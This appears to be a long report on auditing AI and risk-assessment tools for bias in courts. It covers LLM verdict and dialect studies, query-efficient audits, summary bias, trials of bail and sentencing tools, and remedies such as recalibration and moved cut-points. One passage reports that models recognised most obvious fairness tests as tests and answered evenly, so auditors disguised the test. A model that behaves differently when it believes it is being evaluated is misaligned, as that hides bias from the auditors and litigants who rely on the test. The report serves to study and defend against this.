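When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs for the sympathetic defendant and in 24 for the unsympathetic one. The judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction 40% of the time and the unsympathetic defendant's every time. Overall, the model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in an earlier version of the experiment. Posner and Saran doubt that this makes it a better judge, since few people would prefer students to judges, but in a bias test it is good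 for a model to ignore an irrelevant fact.

That result did not hold for every newer model. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect of sympathy, but Llama 4 Scout showed one, as did GPT-4.1 at one of two temperatures. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the subtle cues because they had to shorten some documents to fit its limits. That explanation seems doubtful because they put the cues in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

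No judge mentioned sympathy in their stated reasons, although it influenced their votes. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to evaluate the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge, sympathy affected its evaluation, but its explanations did not mention it either. A tester should compare the reasons given for different versions, because they may show a shift in emphasis, but cannot conclude from the reasons alone that a model is unbiased.

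*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested whether five models responded to victimhood and prestige. The models were two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each read every short scenario ten times, and Liu compared the averages with results from earlier research on people.

| What changed | Effect in the models | Effect in people |
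|---|---|---|
| A student's classmate breaks her iPad, or does not | Her moral character rises by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a 9-point scale | 0.5 points |
| The employer in a discrimination case is prestigious, or ordinary | Compensation is 1.6 to about 3 times as high | 3 times |
| An embezzler is a doctor, or a receptionist | Sentence changes by between −3 and +13 months | +8 months |
| An expert witness comes from Ohio State, or from Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence rises by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10 | 1.5 points |

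The models therefore favoured victims at least as much as people do and mostly responded less to prestige. Individual runs varied widely around these averages. Gemini's awards against the prestigious company ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and ratings for a death sentence from 3 to 9 out of 10. Claude gave no usable answer in either scenario about a criminal sentence.

Liu also found that the models did not rate an assault victim lower for having first consented and then asked the man to stop, whereas people do. But only the two ChatGPT versions rated both that victim and one who had never consented, and they gave each the maximum of 9 out of 9, so the ratings could not show a difference. More generally, ten runs of one scenario show only how the model handles that scenario, and a different embezzlement might have produced a different gap. A doctor who steals from patients may also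 have abused more trust than a receptionist, in which case a longer sentence would not be a bias.

### Dialect

The best-known evidence of racial bias in a model's verdicts comes from models that are now old. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models up to GPT-4 hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard American English. In murder cases, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. The prompts did not state the defendants' race. When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions, so a test that named the group would have missed this bias.

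A trial decided on one tweet is very artificial, and courts would not use models that old. Later studies have compared dialects on newer models, but they measured ratings of texts instead of verdicts. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated text in African American English as less professional, and 18 rated it as more toxic. These ratings make it plausible that newer models would also be biased in their verdicts, but a court would have to test its own model on case files to know.

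Dialect bias may grow when a model reads two people's words together. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 pairs of tweets that had the same meaning but differed in dialect. Three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rated traits such as intelligence and aggression. The gaps between dialects were larger when a model saw both tweets at once than when it rated each separately. A model assisting a judge often reads both sides' statements together because they are in the same file. Testers should therefore include files in which two witnesses speak different dialects, and then swap the witnesses' dialects.

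### When the test itself misleads

Changing a cue often changes more than group membership. A name, for example, can suggest social class as well as race. In the war crimes experiment, the sympathetic defendant was a remorseful Croat and the unsympathetic one was a Serb who mocked the tribunal, so an effect could come from either nationality or remorse.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result of a bias test depends on the cue used to signal a user's race. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2, and signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. They used the direction of bias found with most cues as the reference, and a test with a single cue would have contradicted it 32.4%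 of the time. The majority result isn't necessarily right, but a report should not state that "the model favours white users" if that finding depends on the cue.

Names were also a weak signal. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for only 9% to 36% of prompts with typically Black names, depending on the list of names. A model can therefore pass a name-based test because it didn't infer race from the names. OLMo2, a small open model, never identified users who wrote in African American English as Black, yet the difference between its answers to them and to other users was the largest of the three models. A defendant who speaks that dialect is worse off whether the model reacts to his race or to his grammar. Testers should use several cues and report the results for each separately.

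A model may also behave differently because the request looks like a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) made 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applications, loans and medical triage. When they showed a model one profile under four names and asked for a ranking, it always ranked all four equally. When asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of such requests as a test of fairness or bias. The models also gave equal ranks when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference, but such an obvious test can't reveal one.

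Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test. They had the models rank profiles of different quality and rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often with strong and weak profiles. The models' answers identified it as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. Across all the planned comparisons, which also included ratings and yes-or-no decisions, none of the 36 gaps between groups remained significant after correction. This result is more reassuring than the Chinese results, but the study tested newer models, other kinds of decision and only one cue.

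The researchers also checked whether their test could detect bias by adding artificial biases to the triage rankings. The test measured an added gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. A court can run the same check by altering some of the recorded answers before the analysis, and should publish the smallest gap that its test detects. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as any demographic difference, and the first one listed gained 0.11 positions. When the input is a court file, testers should put each side's documents first in half of the runs.

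The third danger is that the case was in the model's training data. If the model has memorized the outcome of a published appeal, it may repeat that ruling whatever the defendant is called and appear unbiased, yet still show bias in cases it wasn't trained on. Changing the names may not prevent this, because a distinctive legal issue can be enough to identify a case, so Liu also changed settings and amounts. Newly written case files are safer. A tester can also give the model the bare facts, ask which case they come from, and discard any case it identifies.

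### Auditing a model with few queries

An outside auditor who can only send requests to a model may have to pay for each one or stay within a limit. If the model's answers barely vary between runs, the auditor can get a first bound from a sample of randomly chosen matched pairs. If none of 300 pairs gets two different rulings, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true share of pairs with different rulings is below about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%.

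*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents Bounded Active Fairness Auditing, a more elaborate method for models that give scores. It estimates the difference in AUC between two groups. Suppose a model scores documents for relevance in a lawsuit, and lawyers have already marked which ones are relevant. An auditor could use the method to test whether the model ranks documents written by second-language speakers as well as it ranks those written by native speakers.

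1. The auditor sends a small, balanced sample of documents and records the scores.
2. The auditor trains two cheap stand-in models that both roughly reproduce those scores. One makes the AUC gap between the groups as large as it can, and the other makes it as small as it can. Their two gaps are the upper and lower bounds.
3. The auditor sends the documents on which the stand-ins disagree most, because the answers to these will narrow the bounds fastest.
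4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 until the bounds are close enough. If they are 0.09 and 0.13, the estimate is 0.11, give or take 0.02.

The researchers tested this method on online comments, using a model into which they had built a severe bias. To estimate the gap to within 0.02, the method needed 144 queries on average, while a balanced random sample needed 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini, which matched biographies to occupations, the method needed 340 queries and the random sample needed 1,748. At a looser margin of 0.05, they needed 148 and 212, so the method is worth the effort mainly when the auditor needs a precise answer.

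If neither stand-in can imitate the real model, the true gap may lie outside the bounds. Hartmann and colleagues also counted queries until the average error was small enough. They could measure that error because they knew the true gap, but a real auditor can see only the bounds. The method also needs correct labels, so it could suit document review but not sentencing or draft judgments, where nobody can supply the right answer.

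### Summaries and legal research

A judge who uses a model to summarise a file needs to know whether the summary leaves out more of one side's case than the other's. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) presents a way to measure this. A tester lists the relevant facts in the file, labels each as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one side, and checks which ones the summary includes. The score is the percentage of favourable facts included minus the percentage of unfavourable facts included. Suppose a tax file has 20 facts that help the taxpayer and 20 that help the tax authority. A summary that includes 12 of the taxpayer's facts and 9 of the tax authority's scores 60% − 45%, or 15 percentage points in the taxpayer's favour.

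Cho and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 favoured one side when summarising 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions. They asked the models to write as a judge, as a lawyer for one side, or with no assigned role. In criminal cases, summaries written with no role favoured the defence by about 5 points on facts, compared with 1 to 4 points for those written as a defence lawyer. Leaving out the role therefore did not guarantee a neutral summary. However, the variation was as large as these averages, and other language models did the labelling and checking. In private disputes, one checking model found that the summaries with no role favoured the plaintiff by 3 points, while the other found that they favoured the defendant by 4. A court that automates the checking should have lawyers repeat a sample by hand.

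A score of 15 points can also be justified, because one side's facts may matter more. Testers can solve this problem by combining the score with matched cases. They give the model the same tax file twice, once with a law firm acting for the taxpayer and once with the taxpayer acting alone. If the summaries include 12 of the taxpayer's 20 facts in the first version and 8 in the second, and the pattern holds over many files and runs, the importance of the facts cannot explain the difference.

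*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) compared summaries of matched versions of 617 London care records that differed only in the person's gender. Llama 3's summaries did not differ by gender. Google's Gemma mentioned health problems more often for men and played down women's needs more often than men's. The records had at most 500 words and the models date from 2024, so the findings are weak evidence about court files, but the method transfers well. Rickman also tested the software that measured the summaries' tone, and rejected one program because it scored the male and female versions of the original records differently.

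A summary can include a fact but present it differently from the source. Testers can mark every sentence as faithful, altered or added, and count how often the model writes that one side "claims" something while the other "states" it. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) explains that small changes matter in witness statements drafted by a model because, in England and Wales, a defence barrister can use any mismatch between the statement and the witness's evidence in court to attack the witness's credibility. Models also misread idiom and dialect. If a model does this more often with one group's speech, witnesses from that group will seem less reliable. Testers can check for this by having speakers of different dialects give the same account and comparing how many sentences the model alters.

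Models used for legal research need a similar test. The tester asks the same legal question about matched parties and compares the authorities the model returns, checking whether each one exists, which side it helps, and whether the strongest case against that side is missing. Testing the question in both the claimant's and the defendant's words is also useful, because a judge who pastes in a sentence from one side's brief may get back cases that favor that side.

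## Testing the tool together with the people who use it

A score affects someone only when a judge or officer acts on it, and officials may act on the same score differently for different groups. Suppose judges in a county set no money bail for 30% of low-scoring Black defendants and 30% of low-scoring white defendants. A new tool then recommends no money bail for every low-scoring defendant. Judges follow the advice more often for white defendants, so the rate rises to 50% for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants. The tool gave both groups the same advice, but the county now has a new gap of 10 percentage points between them.

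A tool that overstates Black defendants' risk does not affect decisions if judges ignore it. It would still fail a test of its scores alone, while a tool that does make decisions less equal might pass.

### Overrides, decisions and outcomes

A test of the tool and its users together needs three measurements for each group:

- **Overrides.** Among people with the same score, how often do officials depart from the advice? Testers should count lenient and harsh advice separately, because an override of lenient advice hurts the defendant and an override of harsh advice helps.
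- **Decisions with and without the tool.** The tool's effect on a gap is the change for one group minus the change for the other. In the invented county, that is (50 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 10 points.
- **Later outcomes.** These include missed court dates, new arrests and days in jail.

Override rates can mislead unless they are compared with decisions made without the advice, because officials often agree with advice they have never seen. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 75.5% of cases when the judge could see it and 69.9% when the judge could not, according to counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Showing the judge the recommendation therefore raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points.

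### Kentucky: the same advice, unequal benefits

In June 2011, a Kentucky law began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants whose risk scores were low or moderate. Pretrial officers could already tell judges the risk level by phone, so the main change was the recommendation. A judge could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both kinds of case would have followed the same trend without the recommendation. Among white defendants, the recommendation raised the share with no money bail by 17.5 percentage points. Among Black defendants, the share rose by only 9.4 points. Before the law, judges had treated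 Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores about equally.

Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the law, it shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Two invented counties show how this can happen.

| | County 1 | County 2 | Both counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 950 | 600 | 1,550 |
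| Black defendants | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Rise in no-money bail, white defendants | 20 points | 5 points | 14.2 points |
| Rise in no-money bail, Black defendants | 20 points | 5 points | 6.7 points |

Judges in each county treat both races alike, but white defendants gain twice as much overall because more of them live where judges follow the tool's advice. Testers should therefore report results by judge or court as well as for the whole state. Training judges to treat Black and white defendants alike would not close this gap, but persuading County 2's judges to use the advice might.

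Albright suggests that a recommendation protects elected judges from political blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and that judges may expect less protection in racially mixed places. The evidence for that explanation is weak. The link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for whether the county was rural. In a 2025 revision, Albright also lowered the main estimate of the increase in lenient decisions for borderline cases from 50% to 30–40%, and left the racial result out of the abstract and introduction.

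The law changed bail decisions more than it changed who was released. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that the law had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the tool clearly recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the law's initial benefit had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. A test that stopped after six months would have missed this decline.

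### Virginia: overrides that helped one group and hurt another

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving risk scores to people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) first compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who should be similar apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

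The researchers then compared sentences before and after the tool was introduced, with defendants it did not cover as the comparison group. The tool had no net effect on incarceration, because harsher sentences for people with high scores offset lighter ones for people with low scores. Reoffending did not clearly fall. Judges followed the recommendation for an alternative sentence less than half the time.

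By overriding the tool, judges protected young defendants, who received high risk scores because of their age. Young defendants' probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but a simulation suggested that it would have risen by 15 if judges had always followed the tool. A reviewer who treated every override as a failure would have recommended a change that harmed young defendants.

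In their *Online Appendix*, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) show that Black defendants received sentences about 27% longer than others with the same risk score. The difference was about 12% after also controlling for the judge and the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. But they found no evidence that the tool had changed racial disparities statewide, because judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly. An unequal override rate can therefore reflect a disparity that existed before the tool. The statewide result is imprecise, however, and does not rule out a relative increase of about 12% in Black defendants' sentences.

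Disparities widened in the courts that seemed to use the tool most, a change that the statewide average again obscured. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, reports that Black defendants' likelihood of incarceration rose 4 points relative to comparable white defendants, and that their sentences were 17% longer.

A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, by the management researcher Yi-Jen Ho, also found that judges overrode recommendations unevenly. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges rejected recommended alternatives to jail more often for Black defendants, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white defendants. Ho also reports that 14% of people reoffended when judges followed the recommendation, against 25.7% when judges jailed the person instead. He concludes that following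 the advice reduces reoffending, but the comparison cannot prove this, because judges may have jailed the people they correctly saw as riskier.

Testing whether overrides are equal across groups does not show whether they improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the Dane County trial suggests the opposite.

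### The randomised trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County gave judicial officers the PSA in about half of eligible first hearings and withheld it in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived and nobody else knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not influence which cases got the PSA. The officer chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment.

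Random assignment also eases the selective labels problem. Suppose that a trial puts 1,000 cases in each half, with these invented results.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 600 | 610 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

The two halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. With the tool, judges gave that bond to 10 more of them, so they must have set unnecessary cash bail for 10 fewer. They also gave it to 20 fewer people who were then arrested, so the tool prevented 30 mistakes per 1,000 cases. Testers can repeat this calculation for each racial group. The calculation gives the change in the number of false positives but not the false positive rate, which requires the total number of people who would have stayed out of trouble. It also assumes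 that defendants do not behave differently because a judge saw their score.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial. Showing the judge the tool's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's mistakes, either overall or for white, non-white, male or female arrestees. They also estimated that the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, especially on non-white arrestees. In this county, human discretion seems to have protected people from the tool's harsher recommendations.

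*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But among all arrestees, 28% went on to new criminal activity when the score was available and 27% when it was not. The trial also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

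That last result is weaker than it sounds, because detecting a change in the gap between two groups takes about four times as many cases as detecting an equally large change in decisions overall. The trial had roughly 4,700 cases, split almost evenly between white and non-white arrestees, and about a quarter ended in cash bail. This gave it an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points in the racial gap in cash bail. It would probably have detected a change as large as Kentucky's 8 points, but could easily have missed one of 3 or 4.

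Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of effect. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and only about 5% of arrestees seemed to be people whose behaviour depended on the bail decision. If the second explanation is right, even a badly biased tool might leave rearrest rates unchanged while costing one group more money. Testers should therefore report bail amounts and days in jail as well as new arrests.

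A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that county staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

### Which design a court can afford

Random assignment gives the strongest evidence, but it can understate a tool's effect because a judge who sees scores in half of her cases may learn to guess them in the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that an earlier analysis of the Dane County data covered only one judge. The paper reassigned cases to simulated judges to study how a trial's design can change the effect it measures.

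A staged roll-out partly avoids this problem. Courts adopt the tool at different times, ideally in random order, and testers compare courts already using it with courts still waiting.

A simple before-and-after study is the weakest choice. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, switched to the PSA in 2014 and changed related policies. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants without a rise in missed court dates or new charges. These results are encouraging for the reforms as a whole, but they do not show that the tool was responsible.

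| Design | What it can prove | What can mislead | Cost to the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised by case | The effect on decisions and outcomes, for each group | Judges apply what they learn from scored cases to unscored ones | Withholding scores in half of cases, then years of follow-up |
| Staged roll-out | The effect of the tool together with its training and rules | Too few courts, or other changes during the roll-out | Some courts must wait, and all must share data |
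| Before and after, with a comparison group | The effect, if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend | A reform that affects only one group | Mostly an analyst's time |
| Comparison around a cut-point | The effect of the advice on people near the cut-point | It reveals nothing about people with very high or low scores | Mostly an analyst's time |
| Simple before and after | That something changed | Any other change at the same time | Lowest |

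Until a court runs a trial, it doesn't know whether the tool helps, so withholding it from half of the defendants may not deny them anything useful. In Dane County, the tool made no detectable difference to outcomes. A small court has a good reason not to run its own trial, because even a decade might not give it enough cases to compare racial groups. It should join a staged roll-out with other courts, or at least record every recommendation, decision and reason for an override from the first day. It should also record its decisions for a year before introducing the tool, because nobody can reconstruct them properly later.

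### Judges who use language models

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3 the same facts the PSA uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. In every group, it would have imposed far more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. But Llama 3 is an old model. The comparison is also between a model and a judge, while courts mostly need to know how a judge decides with a model's help.

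To test whether checking by judges is an adequate safeguard, a court could randomly choose which files come with an AI summary, then compare rulings with and without one for each group of litigants. Real files differ too much for this to reveal small effects, so the court should also run mock cases. All the judges would receive the full file, but one group would also get a balanced summary and the other a summary that omits some of the tenant's best evidence. If both groups rule alike, the judges are probably catching the omissions. If the second group rules against the tenant more often, checking by judges is not an adequate safeguard, and the court needs to test the summaries themselves much more strictly.

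The court can also ask the parties how fair they found the hearing. Random assignment matters here too, because people who lose tend to rate a hearing as less fair whether a person or AI wrote the summary. The parties should know whether the judge used AI, since the survey is partly meant to measure their reaction to it. Their answers can show whether AI damages trust in the court, but they can't establish that the hearing was fair, because a party may never learn what the summary left out.

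## Correcting a bias that the test finds

A failed test rarely shows what caused the failure. The cause may be a coding error, a distorted label or a cut-point that falls where one group's scores cluster, and each needs a different repair. A team should start with repairs that make the tool more accurate for everyone, because few people will object to them. The remaining repairs shift mistakes from one group to another or replace one kind of mistake with another, so whoever is responsible for the tool should approve them.

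| Remedy | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix data errors | Wrong facts, codes and points | Staff time, and rescoring everyone |
| 2. Change the outcome label | What the tool predicts | New data and a rebuilt tool |
| 3. Drop or reweight predictors | How much each fact counts | Often some accuracy |
| 4. Add a fairness constraint in training | The whole formula | Accuracy, at least as measured by the label |
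| 5. Recalibrate by group | What a score means in each group | Open use of race, and higher scores for some groups |
| 6. Move the cut-point for everyone | How many people get a high rating | More errors of the opposite kind |
| 7. Set cut-points by group | Who gets a high rating at a given score | Unequal treatment of equal scores, with legal risk |
| 8. Restrict the use | Which decisions the score affects | Any benefit the tool had in the other decisions |
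| 9. Withdraw the tool | Everything | Possibly a worse replacement |

After making any of the first seven changes, the team has to run the whole test again on new records, because a change that improves one measure can worsen another.

### Errors, labels and predictors

By January 2021, consultants to the National Institute of Justice had found mistakes in PATTERN's coding and scoring. According to the Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022), the Bureau of Prisons corrected its score sheets and rescored the prisoners affected. It later adopted version 1.3, with weights that the consultants had recalculated from corrected data. The ACLU, in a statement published by the National Institute of Justice, says errors with the tool had misclassified tens of thousands of people. Those errors alone justified the repair, but it did not solve the racial problem, because the consultants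 found differential prediction in the corrected and reweighted versions as well as the original.

Changing the label makes sense when the label seems distorted, as drug arrests often are. Before rebuilding the model, a team can compare its existing scores with the new label to see whether the gap depends on the choice of label. This takes little work if the data exist.

Before it finalised PATTERN in January 2020, the Department also removed predictors that people generally believed to have a racially disparate impact, such as age at first arrest. A less drastic option, which outside experts suggested in 2022, is to give convictions less weight as they age. A team should calculate each group's AUC with and without the change, since a predictor that widens a gap between groups may also make the tool more accurate.

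### Why deleting race does not remove the bias

PATTERN does not use race. On the general tool, the scoring guide in the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) gives men up to 40 points for criminal history and up to 35 for being young. Among men released in the year to September 2018, 33% of white men and 13% of Black men were in the lowest category of criminal history, and about 12% of white men and 22% of Black men were under 30. At their last assessment, white men averaged 30 points and Black men averaged 43. Black men were about 5 percentage points less likely to be rearrested than white men with the same score.

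Leaving race out can make calibration worse. Suppose that equal numbers of people in Group A and Group B have three past arrests, and that police later rearrest 40% of those in Group A and 50% of those in Group B. A model that uses group membership can predict both rates correctly. A model without that information predicts 45% for all of them, which overstates Group A's risk and understates Group B's. If police watch Group A more closely, removing race harms the people it was supposed to protect.

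### Do fairness constraints cost accuracy?

Ordinary training minimizes a model's errors, while constrained training also keeps a chosen gap between groups small. Accuracy usually falls as the gap shrinks. One common method is to train many models, each with different weights on the groups' errors, and let the team choose among them.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute that this fall is a real loss. They analysed 60,789 COMPAS scores from ProPublica's data. Using methods that compare Black people with otherwise similar people, they estimated that being Black raised a person's score by 12 to 19%. They then trained a logistic regression on the data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the regression's predictions. They conclude that such models both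 repeat and amplify bias.

Next, the researchers added fairness constraints and compared the predictions with two-year rearrest records. In the article, a low rating is the "positive" result. The figures below are the article's results for 1,244 people, restated with a high rating as the positive result.

| Model | Rated high | False positives | False negatives | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before demographic parity constraint | 300 | 90 | 231 | 74.2% |
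| After | 23 | 3 | 421 | 65.9% |
| Before equalised odds constraint | 431 | 141 | 151 | 76.5% |
| After | 219 | 39 | 261 | 75.9% |

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the extra false negatives are not necessarily a loss. The tool is supposed to predict violent crime, and arrests measure that badly and with a racial bias. They see no harm to public safety if a constraint shifts the predictions by no more than the bias in the arrests, though they accept that a constraint could overcorrect. They also cite research on "model multiplicity", which suggests that many models can usually achieve the same accuracy, so a less discriminatory one is often available without losing accuracy.

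With the equalised odds constraint, false positives fell by almost three-quarters, while the share of correct predictions barely changed. This result supports the paper's argument better than its discussion suggests. But the constraint did not equalise the odds, since the false negative rate was still 51% for Black people and 72% for others.

The demographic parity result is much harder to defend, because that model rated 98% of people low risk and so barely distinguished between them. An agency could achieve this kind of equality without a tool by rating everyone low risk, which would have been correct for 64.5% of these people.

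The data also limit the wider claims:

- The scores that the regression learned from were COMPAS's own output. The amplification result therefore describes an imitation of COMPAS, whose real formula is secret.
- The article says that its comparisons control for criminal history, but its table of variables lists no past arrests or convictions. Some of the 12 to 19% may reflect differences in people's records.
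- The outcomes come from one Florida county more than a decade ago, and they are rearrests. Nobody knows which people committed crimes without being caught, so the data cannot show whether a constraint corrected too much or too little.

The demographic parity constraint moved a net 204 Black people from high to low risk, and police had rearrested 143 of them. For accuracy not to fall, at least half of the 204, or 102 people, must not have committed the kind of crime that the tool is meant to predict. Even if none of the 61 people without a rearrest committed such a crime, 41 of the 143 rearrests would have to be mistaken or for something else. That is plausible if the tool is meant to predict only violent crime. But violent crime is rare enough that a tool rating everyone low risk would also be right most of the time, so overall accuracy cannot show whether the fairer tool is safe.

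The earlier estimate that Mayson cites, of a 7% rise in violent crime, held the number of detained people constant, while the constrained models in the 2026 article produced fewer high ratings. The two findings are compatible because the effect of a constraint depends on what the agency holds fixed. The objection about biased arrests is also weaker against an estimate of violent crime, since arrests for serious violence match victims' accounts fairly well. A team considering a constraint should compare the old and new models at the same number of high ratings and report both kinds of error.

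### Recalibrating by group

If people with equal scores have different outcome rates, a team can convert each score into the rate observed among people in the same group with that score. In the 2018 release group, the odds of rearrest for Black men were 0.77 times those of white men with the same general score. Each extra point multiplied the odds by about 1.06. The difference between the groups therefore equals ln 0.77 ÷ ln 1.06, or about −4.5 points, so a Black man who scored 44 had roughly the same risk as a white man who scored 39 or 40.

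This method corrects differential prediction directly, but it does not always help minorities. Native American men's odds of rearrest were 1.85 times those of white men with the same score, so it would add about 10 points to their scores. A department that lowered Black men's scores on this evidence would need a good reason not to raise Native American men's. Because the method calibrates the tool to rearrests, it also builds in any difference in how police treat the groups.

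### Moving one cut-point for everyone

The National Institute of Justice publishes enough counts to calculate the effect of a different cut-point shared by all groups. On the general tool for men, a score of 40 or more is rated high. The table compares that cut-point with one of 55, using rearrests or returns to custody within one year. The false positive rates are higher than those for the usual three-year follow-up, because some men counted as false positives at one year were rearrested later.

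| | White men, 40 | White men, 55 | Black men, 40 | Black men, 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 1,938 | 765 | 4,415 | 1,849 |
| False negatives | 961 | 1,813 | 728 | 2,045 |
| FPR | 26% | 10% | 49% | 21% |
| FNR | 32% | 60% | 17% | 49% |
| PPV | 51% | 61% | 44% | 54% |

Moving the cut-point lowers false positives and raises false negatives in both groups. Black men's FPR falls by 28 points and white men's by 16, so the gap narrows from 23 points to 10, but the ratio between the two rates rises slightly, from 1.9 to 2.0. The PPV gap stays at 7 points because moving a cut-point does not change what the scores mean. The tool would give a high rating to 3,739 fewer men who stayed out of trouble, but it would miss 2,169 more of those who did not. The agency has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

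The Attorney General made a smaller change of this kind in April 2022 by raising the cutoff between low and medium risk on both general tools. The Department of Justice said the change was meant to let more prisoners earn time credits, reduce racial disparities and protect public safety. It estimated the effect using data on people released in the 2016 and 2017 fiscal years.

| Men in the two lower categories | Before | After |
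|---|---|---|
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% |
| Asian | 70.0% | 78.9% |
| All men | 44.0% | 55.2% |

The Department reported that the ratio of white to Black men's rates fell from 1.76 to 1.42, but its own percentages put the later ratio at 1.51. The gap between the two rates narrowed by only about 2 percentage points, from 24.0 to 22.1. But the disparity in high ratings grew, with Black men going from 1.54 to 1.64 times as likely as white men to get one. Among women, the gap between white and Black prisoners narrowed from 5.1 points to 4.3.

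The change still helped the additional 11% of Black men who moved into the lower categories, but it did little for equality between Black and white men. It helped fewer people than the table suggests, because the Department kept the violent tools' cut-points unchanged as a safety check, and a higher rating on the violent tool overrides the general one. The Department also acknowledged that new cut-points would not directly correct differential prediction. The published reviews give no error rates at the old cut-points for the 2018 group, so they do not show how much the change reduced the gap in false positives. At the new cut-points, the three-year false positive rate was 39% for Black men and 19% for white men.

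### Separate cut-points by race, and separate scales by sex

Suppose the Department kept the cut-point at 40 for white men and raised it to 55 for Black men. In the one-year figures, the FPRs would be much closer, at 26% for white men and 21% for Black men, and so would the PPVs, at 51% and 54%. But the FNRs would be further apart, at 32% and 49%, and a Black man with a score of 50 could earn the extra time credits while a white man with the same score could not.

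In the United States, that rule would probably count as disparate treatment and face strict scrutiny, as would recalibrating by race. A common cut-point avoids this problem, which may be why the Department started with one, though it promised to consider "all legally permissible options".

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think the law leaves more room. They offer three arguments:

- Race already causes higher scores, so removing that effect ends a difference in treatment and does not create one.
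- As Hellman argues, using race to work out which other facts should count is not necessarily disparate treatment.
- A constraint that removes bias added by the model is not affirmative action, so the Supreme Court's doctrine on affirmative action, including its 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, should not prevent it.

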